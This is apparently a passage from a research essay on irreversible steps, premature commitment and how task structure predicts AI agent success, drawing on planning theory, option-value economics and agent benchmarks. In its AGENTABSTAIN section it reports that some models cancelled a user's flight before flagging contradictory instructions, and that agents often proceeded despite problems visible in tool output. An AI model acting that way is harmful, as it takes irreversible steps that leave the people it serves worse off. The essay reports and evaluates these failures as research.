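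The reachability and cost definitions can disagree. If an organiser emails 20 guests the wrong room number, the step is irreversible by reachability because the emails can't be unsent, but reversible by cost because a correction takes a minute. The wedding guest who boards the wrong express can be back on the same platform by evening with only the time changed, so that step is reversible by reachability. It is irreversible by cost because they have missed the wedding.

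Reachability therefore depends on what the state includes. Every step is irreversible if the state includes the time of day, but otherwise even boarding the wrong train is reversible. The harm a step does to the goal is a better guide to success, but somebody has to decide how much harm matters, and reachability is easier for a program to check.

### Dead ends that a planner can't see

An irreversible step doesn't always lead to a dead end. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, sorted 30 standard test domains for planning programs by whether their irreversible steps lead to dead ends. A domain is a family of similar problems, such as delivering parcels by truck. The classes depend on the program's heuristic, a quick estimate of how many steps remain. A heuristic can also return infinity, which marks a state as a dead end. Hoffmann considers only heuristics that are never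 wrong when they do this.

| Class | Irreversible steps | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected | None | None |
| Harmless | Some | None |
| Recognised | Some | Some, and the heuristic returns infinity at all of them |
| Unrecognised | Some | Some, and the heuristic gives a finite estimate for at least one |

In one of the domains, a lift has to take passengers to their floors. In the simple version, delivering a passenger is irreversible but harmless, because no order of stops leaves anyone stranded. Adding rules about who may enter which floor and which way the lift may travel can create unrecognised dead ends.

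Dead ends that the heuristic fails to detect are the hardest case because the planner has no sign that it has gone wrong. Hoffmann's heuristic counts the actions still needed, assuming that actions never use up or destroy anything. Suppose a delivery van has two legs left to drive, each leg takes one can of fuel, and after a detour the van has only one can and nowhere to buy more. The heuristic doesn't subtract the fuel used on the first leg, so it estimates that the goal is two steps away. It returns infinity, meaning that the goal is unreachable, only after the van has driven the first leg and emptied the can.

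Other dead ends take longer to recognise. Hoffmann defines the depth of an unrecognised dead end as the number of states a planner can reach from it by passing only through unrecognised dead ends. For each domain with such dead ends, he constructed problems where this depth is as large as you like. He also proved that every region of unrecognised dead ends contains a trap, where the planner can search forever without finding a state that looks closer to the goal.

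Of the 30 domains, 24 had no unrecognised dead ends. This is a strong result because, as *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) explains, one unrecognised dead end in one problem puts the whole domain in the worst class. But researchers designed or chose these domains as tests, so the figure doesn't show how common such dead ends are in ordinary work.

The class depends on the planner as well as the problem. A heuristic that tracked fuel would recognise the van's dead end at once. Hoffmann's planners search before anyone acts, so a dead end wastes only computing time, but an AI agent that acts as it goes can make its goal unreachable.

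### Learning which steps are one-way

Hoffmann's proofs require a formal description of every action, which an agent in a web browser doesn't have. In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed that an agent could estimate reversibility from its own experience by learning which of two observations comes first. In recordings of a kitchen, intact glasses always come before broken ones, while open doors come before closed ones about as often as after them.

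*Learning to Undo* (2025) sets out their measure, called precedence. For an earlier state *s* and a possible next state *s*′, it is

$$\psi(s', s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{pairs in which } s' \text{ comes after } s]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{pairs of } s \text{ and } s' \text{ in either order}]}$$

where the averages run over many runs of an agent whose behaviour stays fixed. The score of an action is the average of *ψ* over the states it may lead to. If an open door comes after a closed one in 104 of 200 pairs, opening the door scores 0.52, and a score near 0.5 suggests that the action is reversible. If the broken glass comes later in all 200, breaking it scores 1, which suggests that it is irreversible.

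In practice the method compares only observations within a set number of steps of each other. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it as a classifier that learns to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. Nobody has to label actions as safe or dangerous, because the order of events in the recordings provides the labels.

The score reflects what the agent does, which may differ from what it could do. If an agent opens windows and never closes them, opening a window will look irreversible. So will any step that takes longer to undo than the time span being compared. Precedence also doesn't measure harm. Filing a finished tax return and shredding the only copy of it would both score close to 1. The agent also needs many recordings of a step to estimate its score, which is feasible in a simulator but not for a lease that a tenant signs once.

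### Sorting an agent's tools by hand

When an agent has a known set of tools, people can judge directly how reversible its actions are. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) does this by sorting actions into four classes, to study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working.

| Class | What the agent can do about the effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
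| Reversible | Undo it exactly with another action | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | Make the result acceptable, at a price | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing, or nothing at a reasonable price | Deleting the only copy of some data |

The scheme uses both definitions of irreversibility. Reachability separates reversible actions from compensable ones, and cost separates compensable actions from irreversible ones.

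If the user's new request conflicts with an earlier compensable action, the agent has to carry out the compensation, however well it plans. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the request. Better planning afterwards can't change this, but better tools can, such as a booking service that adds a way to cancel. An agent can also delay irreversible steps until it knows more.

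Zhai and colleagues summarise a task *T* by its reversibility ratio:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of idempotent and reversible tools}}{\text{number of tools}}$$

They conclude that a run of *n* actions contains, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions whose cost is unavoidable. If the ratio *ρ* is 0.75, a 20-action run would contain an average of at least five such actions.

This lower bound is a number of actions, so it doesn't measure how much damage each can do. An agent with three harmless tools and one that sends reminders has a ratio of 0.75. If we replace the reminder tool with one that wipes servers, the ratio is still 0.75.

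The bound can also fail because it concerns the actions an agent takes, while the ratio counts the tools available. It holds only if the agent uses the costly tools at least in proportion to their number. One test task, planning an event, has 15 steps, and the first eight are searches and drafts. At a ratio of 0.25, the bound implies at least 11 costly actions, but only the last seven steps could be costly. Even a costly action does no harm unless the new request conflicts with it.

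To test the theory, Zhai and colleagues ran the language model DeepSeek-V3 1,008 times on three office tasks with simulated tools. The user made a new request that contradicted something the agent had just done. In one version, the agent undid its work back to the earliest conflicting action and replanned from there. A separate copy of the same model graded the results from 1 to 5. When every tool was harmless or reversible, this agent scored 3.70, which was 0.19 points below an agent that knew about the request from the start. The gap was 0.77 points when 75% of the tools were harmless or reversible, 0.68 at 50% and 0.44 at 25%.

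Some costly tools clearly made it harder to adapt, but more of them didn't widen the gap. (The paper's text gives the last gap as 0.87, which doesn't match the scores in its table.) The agent that knew about the request from the start had nothing to undo, but it also did worse at lower ratios, falling to 3.36, so those tasks were probably harder for other reasons too.

### The migration without a backup

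A count of tools is a poor predictor of success unless we also know how often the agent makes mistakes and how many it repairs. The agent in the invented database migration succeeds 61% of the time only because automatic tests and the old database let it repair 95% of its mistakes. Without them, it would complete all 200 steps about 0.0035% of the time. The duration, the number of steps and the 5% error rate are the same in both versions, so METR's curve predicts the same success rate for both.

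Even a small number of irreversible steps does serious harm. If the agent can't repair mistakes at *k* of the 200 steps, its chance of success is

$$P = 0.95^{k} \times 0.9975^{\,200-k}$$

With 10 such steps it succeeds 37% of the time, and with 50 it succeeds 5% of the time.

The other quantities might not stay the same when steps can't be undone. People take more care when they know a step is irreversible, which would lengthen the measured duration, so duration would reflect some of the danger. An agent might take more care too, but to get back to 61% with no recovery at all, it would have to cut its error rate twentyfold, from 5% to 0.25%.

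### Why METR's tasks rarely punish a mistake

METR's task suite provides little evidence on how agents cope with irreversible steps. Kwa and colleagues list as a limitation that "very few tasks are punishing of single mistakes", and contrast this with chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning. The one exception they mention is submitting an answer too early on an HCAST task.

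Part of their reason is the expected cost of timing people, which is highest for punishing tasks because METR pays for failed attempts but calculates durations only from successful ones. If one person in five completed a punishing eight-hour task, METR would have to pay for up to 40 hours of work to get one usable time.

METR rated its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 properties that make work messy, two of which concern irreversibility. The first is that the agent would have difficulty returning to the starting state. The second is that a fairly weak practitioner, at the 20th percentile, has more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the task that permanently lowers the score they can achieve. The second covers partial losses as well as dead ends, but excludes irreversible mistakes that hardly anyone would make.

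For each additional property a task had, models' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's duration would predict. That figure covers all 16 properties together, and some of them, such as whether the task comes from real life, have little to do with irreversibility. Kwa and colleagues also chose properties that they expected to be hard for current models, which may exaggerate the effect. The result fits the claim that irreversible mistakes lower success rates beyond what duration predicts, but it can't show how much of the effect they account for.

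### Acting first and objecting afterwards

An agent can avoid irreversible mistakes by noticing a problem before it acts. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task is identical except for one change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two documents that contradict each other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that decides at random gets at most a quarter.

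For each run, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the critical action, and a language model judged whether its final reply was a refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the tasks where they should stop.

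The table divides the runs on tasks where the agent should have stopped.

| Did the agent act? | Did it refuse or ask? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 59.9% |
| No | No | 17.8% |
| Yes | No | 19.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.6% |

The last row contains 115 runs in which the agent acted and then told the user that it had held back or that something was wrong. In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed this out, which left the user with no flight. Such runs were much more common in some models than in others. They made up 10.1% of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that involved changing something, and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's.

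Missing information didn't cause most of the failures. In the scenarios where the problem came to light during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output in 74% of the failed runs and went ahead anyway. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the most common mistake in their failed runs was a wrong decision despite adequate information.

The models refused about as often in tasks that involved changing something (63.0%) as in those that only asked for information (62.0%). Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the prospect of irreversible effects doesn't make models more cautious. However, they count any action that changes the environment as critical, including some that the agent could undo, such as writing a file it could later delete. A more direct test would use pairs of tasks that involve the same action but let the agent undo it in only one of them.

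### How to score irreversibility

An evaluator who wants to add irreversibility to a benchmark could count a task's irreversible steps, calculate their share of all steps, estimate the damage they can do, or measure how long a mistake takes to show. These measures can rank the same two tasks differently. The table compares two invented tasks and counts a step as irreversible if no action restores the earlier state. In the migration, the irreversible step is deleting the old database at the end, and the mistake is deleting it while records are missing from the new one.

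| | Emailing invitations | Moving customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 | 200 |
| Irreversible steps | 20 | 1 |
| Share of all steps | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a mistake at each | 5% | 5% |
| Damage from one mistake | $5 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected damage | $5 | $50,000 |
| Time until a mistake shows | 1 hour | 1 month |

Sending the invitations is the more irreversible task by count and by share, but the migration is 10,000 times worse by expected damage. The share is the least useful of these measures because harmless steps lower it. If the organiser also had to read 40 files before sending the invitations, the share would fall from 50% to 25%, but the risk would stay the same.

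We can calculate expected damage from the error rates and recovery probabilities in the formula for success, by adding the loss *Lᵢ* that an unrepaired mistake at each step would cause:

$$D = \sum_i e_i\,(1 - r_i)\,L_i$$

If *L* is the resulting fall in the chance of success, this comes close to the gap that defines a consequential choice. An agent that can easily undo a wrong choice still has a good chance of succeeding after it, so the gap is small. But the gap covers only harm to the agent's own goal. An agent that wipes a colleague's files to make room for its own may complete its task perfectly, and the loss would show up only in a measure of damage. *L* is also difficult to estimate, and two evaluators could disagree about what value to assign to a lost customer record.

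How long a mistake goes unnoticed matters even when every step is reversible, because the agent may have to undo everything it has built on the mistake. Zhai and colleagues simulated this by varying when the user's new request arrived. If it came before any costly action, the agent had no work to discard. If it came just after the first costly action, the agent discarded 0.49 steps on average. This rose to 1.28 when the request came near the end and 2.10 when it came after the last costly action. An agent that always started from scratch discarded 5.33, 6.67 and 7.67 steps at the same points. These runs used a scripted stand-in for the language model, so they show how rework grows but not how well a real agent would handle it.

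To predict success, an evaluator could start by counting the steps where a mistake would permanently lower the achievable score, and estimating how often agents make mistakes there. METR's rating of irreversible mistakes already records something similar as a yes or no for each task. To check whether the count matters, the evaluator could give agents the same task with and without a backup they can restore. People would need to attempt both versions too, because they might work more slowly without the backup. If people took about as long on both versions but agents' success rates differed, task duration would not explain the difference.

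## Committing before uncertainty is resolved

Committing early is dangerous when a step is both irreversible and uncertain. An irreversible step does no harm if the agent knows it is right, and a guess does little harm if the agent can easily undo it. Suppose an agent has to choose between two suppliers, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and is 60% confident that it knows which is which. If it signs a binding contract now, the choice is worth 60 on average. If it first waits for a test that costs 15 and reveals the right supplier, the choice is worth 85.

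Suppose the agent can switch suppliers at a cost of 20 when it discovers a mistake. Signing at once then yields 100 60% of the time and 80 otherwise, an average of 92, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. The agent should wait in only one of the four cases in the table.

| Agent's confidence | Can it switch later? | Commit now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | 100 | 85 |
| 100% | Yes, for 20 | 100 | 85 |
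| 60% | Yes, for 20 | 92 | 85 |
| 60% | No | 60 | 85 |

Let *p* be the agent's confidence, *c* the cost of switching and *w* the cost of waiting. Committing now loses (1 − *p*)*c* on average and waiting loses *w*, so the agent should commit now if

$$(1-p)\,c < w$$

At 60% confidence, the agent should commit only if switching later would cost less than 37.5. If the contract is binding, a mistake costs the full 100, so the agent should sign only if it is more than 85% confident.

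This assumes that the agent always discovers a mistake in time. If it does so only with probability *r*, signing now with a switching cost of 20 is worth 60 + 32*r*, and waiting is worth more when *r* is below 78%. An agent that rarely notices its mistakes should therefore wait even when switching is cheap.

### Option value and the value of information

If someone told the agent the right supplier for free, the choice would be worth 100 instead of 60. The difference, 40, is the value of perfect information. For an unknown fact *θ* and options *a* with payoffs *U*, it is

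$$\text{VPI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

In the first term, the agent learns the fact before it chooses, while in the second it has to choose the option that is best on average.

Economists studying conservation connected this idea to irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, considered land that an owner can either preserve or permanently develop. An owner who preserves it can decide again after learning what each use is worth. Analysts who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages miss this advantage and so favour development too much. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits doing this himself.

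The missing amount is the option value of preserving the land. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) interprets it as the value of information to an owner who has not yet developed the land. It depends on being able to learn something, not on a dislike of risk. Without the supplier test, waiting would cost 15 and leave the agent as unsure as before, with a choice worth 45.

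Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built now is worth $1,100 on average, so it passes the usual investment test. But a firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price rises. That plan is worth about $295 today, compared with $100 for building now, so the option to wait is worth about $195.

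Fisher's argument that the two option values are the same holds only if waiting would be better than committing even with nothing to learn. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. The environmental version measures what learning adds once the agent has decided to wait, which for the suppliers is 85 − 45 = 40. Dixit and Pindyck's version measures the net gain from waiting instead of committing, which is 85 − 60 = 25. The net gain is more useful for judging when to commit because it includes the cost of waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

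Some firms seem to take the value of waiting into account when they invest. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory explained both the size and the timing of Canadian copper mines' capacity investments. The case for delay is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. If a firm can commit in part, the chance to learn more later doesn't always justify committing less today, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it does in more cases than economists had recognised.

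### What a measure of commitment would record

A measure of commitment under uncertainty would record, for each choice, how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much it would lose by switching, how likely it is to notice a mistake in time, and how much it would lose by waiting for the missing fact.

It should also separate the risk in the task from the agent's poor timing. An agent that signs the binding contract at once gets 60 instead of 100. Of the 40 it loses, 15 is unavoidable, because even an agent with perfect timing has to pay for the test. The other 25 comes from committing too early. A wedding guest who boards a train without reading the departure board incurs this avoidable kind of loss. If a landlord never reveals the lowest acceptable rent, the tenant's loss is unavoidable, however patient they are. Only the unavoidable part describes the task, and it still depends on what the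 agent knows at the start. An evaluator would therefore have to fix a standard level of knowledge, much as METR times people who already have the relevant expertise.

Real tasks rarely come with payoffs, but an evaluator could use the chance of success instead. The evaluator could test this directly with Shen and colleagues' method of restarting an agent partway through a run. They would restart the agent many times just before a commitment and tell it the missing fact in half of the runs. If it succeeded in 70% of those runs and 40% of the others, the fact would be worth 30 percentage points to that agent. In a third set of runs, the evaluator could tell the agent to look for the fact before choosing, to see how much of that gain it could get by waiting. This test works only when the evaluator knows the fact the agent was missing.

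Duration can hide this kind of risk because METR times only successful attempts. If ten people guess immediately instead of spending an hour finding out the answer, and six guess right, the task looks short, even though a careful person would need the extra hour to complete it reliably.

### When giving up options is an advantage

The suppliers in the example don't react to what the agent does. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that giving up options can be an advantage against an opponent who does react.

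Suppose two cinema chains are considering a town that can support only one cinema. If only one builds, it earns 50, but if both build, each loses 10. One chain signs a building contract with a cancellation fee, and its rival sees the contract before deciding. If the fee is 5, the rival expects the first chain to cancel rather than lose 10, so it builds, and the first chain loses 5. If the fee is 20, the first chain would build even if its rival did, so the rival stays away and the first chain earns 50. A higher switching cost could only make signing now less attractive to the agent choosing a supplier, but here the higher fee turns a loss of 5 into a gain of 50. The tactic depends on the rival seeing the contract before signing its own, since both chains lose if both commit.

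A rival also makes waiting less valuable. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a cinema in the town would lose 60 because hardly anyone there wants to see films. Building now is worth 6 on average. Without a rival, the chain could survey the town first and build only if there was demand, which is worth 30 minus the cost of the survey. If the rival would build in the meantime, waiting is worth nothing, so the chain should build now despite the uncertainty. A measure that ignored the rival would wrongly count this as committing too early.

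Pankaj Ghemawat, a business scholar, argued in *Commitment* (1991) that a few large, hard-to-reverse commitments shape a firm's strategy because they limit what it can do for years afterwards. If he is right, an evaluator could learn a lot about a strategy from a handful of choices. But his claim is about firms and may not apply to other kinds of plan. In the coding runs Shen and colleagues measured, only about a third of the failures came from a single decisive step.

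### How much of a plan to fix in advance

An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to decide how much of its plan to commit to before it looks again. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) compares two extremes. In the main game, the agent has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. It knows where the coin is but not how the rooms connect. A cautious agent plans only as far as it can see, usually into the next room. A bold agent guesses the missing connections, plans the whole route, and replans only when a move fails. Some bold agents also received accurate statistics about the maps, such as that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of them.

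The table gives per-problem averages across three models (DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), each attempting 100 problems. Every version reached the coin at least 99% of the time, so the approaches differed mainly in cost.

| Approach | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Bold, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bold, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
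| Bold at first, cautious after failures, with statistics | 1.1 | 2.9 |

As with the suppliers, whether boldness is better depends on how many extra calls it is worth making to avoid one failure. Without statistics, the bold agent makes about 0.6 fewer calls but has nearly three more failures, so boldness is better only if avoiding a failure is worth less than about a fifth of a call. With statistics, it makes 1.8 fewer calls and has 1.5 more failures, which raises the threshold to about 1.2 calls.

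Longer routes are riskier for a bold agent because more of its guesses have to be right. Without statistics, the bold agent averaged 1.9 failures on routes of two moves and 4.2 on routes of five or six, while the cautious agent's average stayed below 0.1.

The models gave the statistics too much weight. In another version of the experiment, each model wrote a formal description of the map and a separate program planned the route. The models often entered likely connections as if they were facts. Gemini sometimes re-entered a connection that it had already found to be missing.

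Huang and colleagues recommend caution where failures are irreversible, as in automated laboratory work, but they didn't test this, because a failed move in their game leaves the agent where it was. They also never gave the statistics to the cautious agents, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having information from the benefit of committing to it. In a second set of tasks, based in a household, cautious agents again failed less often when the model wrote the plan itself, but more often when the model wrote a formal description.

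*PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes Sokoban, a game in which mistakes can be permanent. The player pushes boxes towards a goal but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good. Li and colleagues trained a model to choose its moves and how many of them (1, 2, 4 or 8) to carry out before looking again, with a limit on the number of looks. In one example, an agent that always makes four moves at a time miscounts and traps a box on the third. The trained agent looks again straight after the risky push and solves the puzzle.

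Across seven settings, the trained agent's success rate was 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points higher than that of the same model with the best fixed number of moves. The gain was smallest in Sokoban, where mistakes can be irreversible (from 32.8% to 35.9%), and largest in a sliding-tile puzzle where the player can undo every move (from 45.3% to 60.9%). This counts against a simple link between irreversibility and the importance of timing, but the agent could look only 6 times in Sokoban, compared with 15 in the sliding puzzle. The best fixed number of moves in Sokoban was 8, the highest available, so the agent may have had too few looks to be careful.

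Models without this training aren't reliably good at choosing how often to look. When GPT-5.6-Terra chose for itself, it solved 57.8% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 43.8% for the best fixed number that Li and colleagues tried. On short science tasks, however, it did worse, at 46.3% compared with 58.2%.

### Committing to a belief

An agent can commit to a belief as well as to an action, by settling on a conclusion and no longer taking contrary evidence seriously. Changing its mind later has no direct effect on the outside world, but it may already have acted on the belief. In the supplier example, an agent that is wrongly 95% sure calculates that signing now is worth 95 and waiting is worth 85, so it signs and gets a contract worth 60. An agent can also make one kind of commitment without the other. A tenant may have to accept or refuse an offer while still unsure, and a researcher may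 be convinced of a theory without having acted on it.

In *DEEPREWIND*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tried to stop research agents, which search the web and write reports, from settling on claims too early. Before the agent accepts a claim, a language model estimates how far the claim would narrow the competing hypotheses, how much contrary evidence it would suppress, and how much later work the agent would have to redo if the claim were wrong. The system averages these three estimates into an irreversibility score and multiplies it by the chance that further research won't expose a contradiction. If the result is too high, the system can block the claim. If later evidence overturns an accepted claim, the system withdraws it and any work that depends on that claim alone.

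With GPT-4o as the agent, later evidence overturned 13.1% of accepted claims with the system and 31.7% without it. When the agent started from the least plausible of five beliefs, the system reduced the share from 46.4% to 20.2%. Across four models, the reports contained 3.6 percentage points more of the findings they should have included, and the runs took 14% longer. The system's score is close to the measure proposed above, since it combines how serious a mistake would be with the chance of missing it. But Abaskohi and colleagues didn't check the individual estimates against known answers, and their count of overturned claims leaves out false claims that the agent never found evidence against.

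Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call early commitment premature only if it prevents a useful revision. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal states at the fourth step across runs. The more alike these states were, the less the runs varied in length (a correlation of −0.35), though much of this was because the runs had found the same documents. The similarity didn't distinguish questions the model reliably got right from those it reliably got wrong.

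They also told the agent partway through to commit to a reasoning strategy. The length of its runs varied 28% less than after an equally long neutral instruction, but its accuracy was almost the same, at 90.8% and 90.2%. An agent can therefore become more consistent without becoming more accurate. This suggests another possible reason why METR's repeated runs of a task so often end the same way. An agent that fails every time may be settling on the same wrong belief in each run.

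## Which measure predicts success in open-ended strategy

To find out which measure best predicts success, researchers would have to compare the measures on the same tasks. If the tasks that need deep plans came from one benchmark and the tasks with irreversible commitments came from another, a difference in success rates might come from the subject matter, the software or the scoring.

### What a fair test requires

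The tasks would also need human times, so that researchers could check whether structure predicts failure among tasks of equal duration.

Researchers could adapt Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data to test this. Nguyen and Fithian estimate a difficulty *θ* for each task from the results of 26 AI systems. A system's odds of success depend on its ability minus the task's difficulty. Difficulty in turn depends on the task's human time *T*, through a curve *f* that they fit to the data. To test a measure of structure *z*, such as sequential depth or the number of irreversible steps, we could add a term for it:

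$$\theta = f(\log T) + \gamma z + \varepsilon$$

Here *γ* is the effect of structure among tasks of equal duration, and *ε* is the difficulty that neither duration nor structure explains. If *γ* is close to zero, the measure of structure adds little to what duration already explains.

A model with enough adjustable terms can fit almost any set of past results, so the measure should also improve predictions for tasks not used to fit the model. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups and predicted the results in each group with a model fitted to the other four. Dividing the individual tasks at random could have put near copies of a task in both the fitting and test data, which would have made prediction look easier than it is.

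One scoring rule for predictions of success is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are lease negotiations, where the agent succeeds 38% of the time, and half are stretches of a database migration, where it succeeds 99% of the time. Every task takes 40 minutes, so someone who knows only the duration would predict 68.5% for each and average a Brier score of 0.22. Someone who also knows the kind of task would predict 38% or 99% and average 0.12.

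Real measures are harder to separate from duration. If a measure has a correlation of *ρ* with duration, researchers can estimate its separate effect from *n* tasks only as precisely as they could from *n*(1 − *ρ*²) tasks if the two were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, a hundred tasks give only as much precision as 19 uncorrelated ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by building tasks in which the measure doesn't rise with duration, such as long tasks with a depth of one and short tasks with a depth of ten.

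A new measure should also predict success better than the opinion of someone who knows the task, which is much easier to collect. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 task writers rated each task as easy, medium or hard. Huang and colleagues found that these ratings correlated at −0.46 with how often models passed. Difficulty labels from automatic task generation were almost useless, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11.

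### What duration leaves unexplained

On METR's tasks, it is hard to find a better predictor of success than duration. Nguyen and Fithian's two models used only a task's human time and its family, and they made better predictions than a version of METR's curve in all 12 comparisons. Much of the improvement came from letting difficulty level off between 2 and 30 minutes, so some of the scatter around METR's curve comes from the curve's shape. A study that tested task structure against METR's original curve might credit structure with an improvement that a better curve would have produced alone.

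Duration still misses something that affects many AI systems alike. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on each task departed from what the task's length predicted. These departures had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so a task that is harder or easier for one model than its length predicts tends to be so for others.

The 2-to-30-minute tasks would be a good place to look for the missing property. Average difficulty hardly changes with duration in this range, so duration can explain little of the variation in difficulty between these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that if difficulty varies widely where the average is flat, either difficulty is hard to predict or nobody has found the right predictor. Timing people on tasks this short also costs little.

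METR's ratings of task messiness are the closest existing test of structure. METR counted how many of 16 messiness properties each task had. On the HCAST tasks, this count accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that remained after allowing for task length, and success rates fell by about 8 percentage points per property.

Several of the 16 properties matter in strategy, besides the two about irreversibility. They include a limited resource that the agent can't replenish, an environment that changes even if the agent does nothing, and opponents who exploit the agent's mistakes. None of them measures how many choices a task involves, how many options each choice has, or how many rounds must happen in sequence.

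Kwa and colleagues tested only the total across the 16 properties. If the properties were independent and equally common, the slope of 8.1 points would be the average of their separate effects. Irreversible mistakes might then lower success by 40 points while the other properties lowered it by an average of 6, or have no effect while the others averaged 8.6. METR already has the ratings to test each property separately, but the estimates would be imprecise because there are only 97 HCAST tasks and the properties often occur together.

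The slope should be treated with caution for two other reasons. Longer tasks tend to be messier, and the analysis uses METR's original curve, so errors in the curve's shape could affect the result. The tasks also cover only the lower half of the 16-point scale, with an average score of 3.2 and none above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. At a score of 12, a straight line would put success 71 percentage points below that of an average task of the same length. This is impossible for any task on which the agent would otherwise succeed less than 71% of the time, so the effect must level off at some point.

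Messiness doesn't seem to have slowed AI systems' progress. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. We can infer little about strategy from this, because even the messier tasks are fairly tidy compared with a research project.

METR also made a messier version of a task in which the agent has to find a fact in a collection of research documents. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and stopped naming the relevant report in the instructions. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. When the instructions didn't name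 the report, it searched more widely.

Human time more than doubled while the model's success rate rose, whereas METR's curve predicts that success falls as human time increases. This is only one task with about a hundred runs, and METR changed the instructions as well as the files. But a test of structure would need experiments like this one, in which researchers change a task, time people again and rerun the agents.

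The guessing in this example was common. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1 and found that in 16 of them the agent gave up too early, often submitting an answer before it had looked at everything it needed. Poor planning or a poor choice of tool caused only 6. Submitting an answer ends the task, so an agent that submits early makes an irreversible choice before it knows the relevant facts. Premature commitment can therefore cause many failures even in a suite where few other steps are irreversible, although newer models may make this mistake less often.

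### Longer tasks and more constraints

The link between duration and difficulty looks weaker at first outside software engineering. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 44.4% of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes are hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of tasks that take 30 minutes to two hours and 76.3% of longer ones. A task counts as hard if five models earned on average less than 30% of the available points, so these percentages are not failure rates.

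If the comparison includes all 108 benchmark tasks, the percentages fit only one split, with 9 short tasks, 61 medium ones and 38 long ones. The 44.4% is then four of the nine short tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 73%. XLANG Lab, which built the benchmark, concludes that METR's time-horizon trends carry over only partly to computer work, but nine short tasks are weak support for that conclusion.

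Duration does better at predicting whether agents finish a task completely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. Partial scores stayed high even on the longest tasks. The average task has about 27 separately scored requirements. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would meet all 27 only 25% of the time. Long tasks may therefore be hard to finish simply because they have more requirements.

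Agents did worst when they had to find information missing from the instructions and keep track of it as it changed. In one task, the agent approves purchase orders while new messages arrive. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the supplier requirements. Agents often failed to revise their earlier decisions, even though they could have gone back to the spreadsheet and reversed them.

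For predicting success, this is as bad as an irreversible step, and the recovery probability would include it even though a count of irreversible steps would not. Agents also put little effort into recovery, which took up less than 7% of the activity of every model examined. But changing circumstances weren't a major obstacle overall. On the ten tasks where the situation changes as the agent works, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned about 45% of the available points, compared with about 49% on the whole benchmark.

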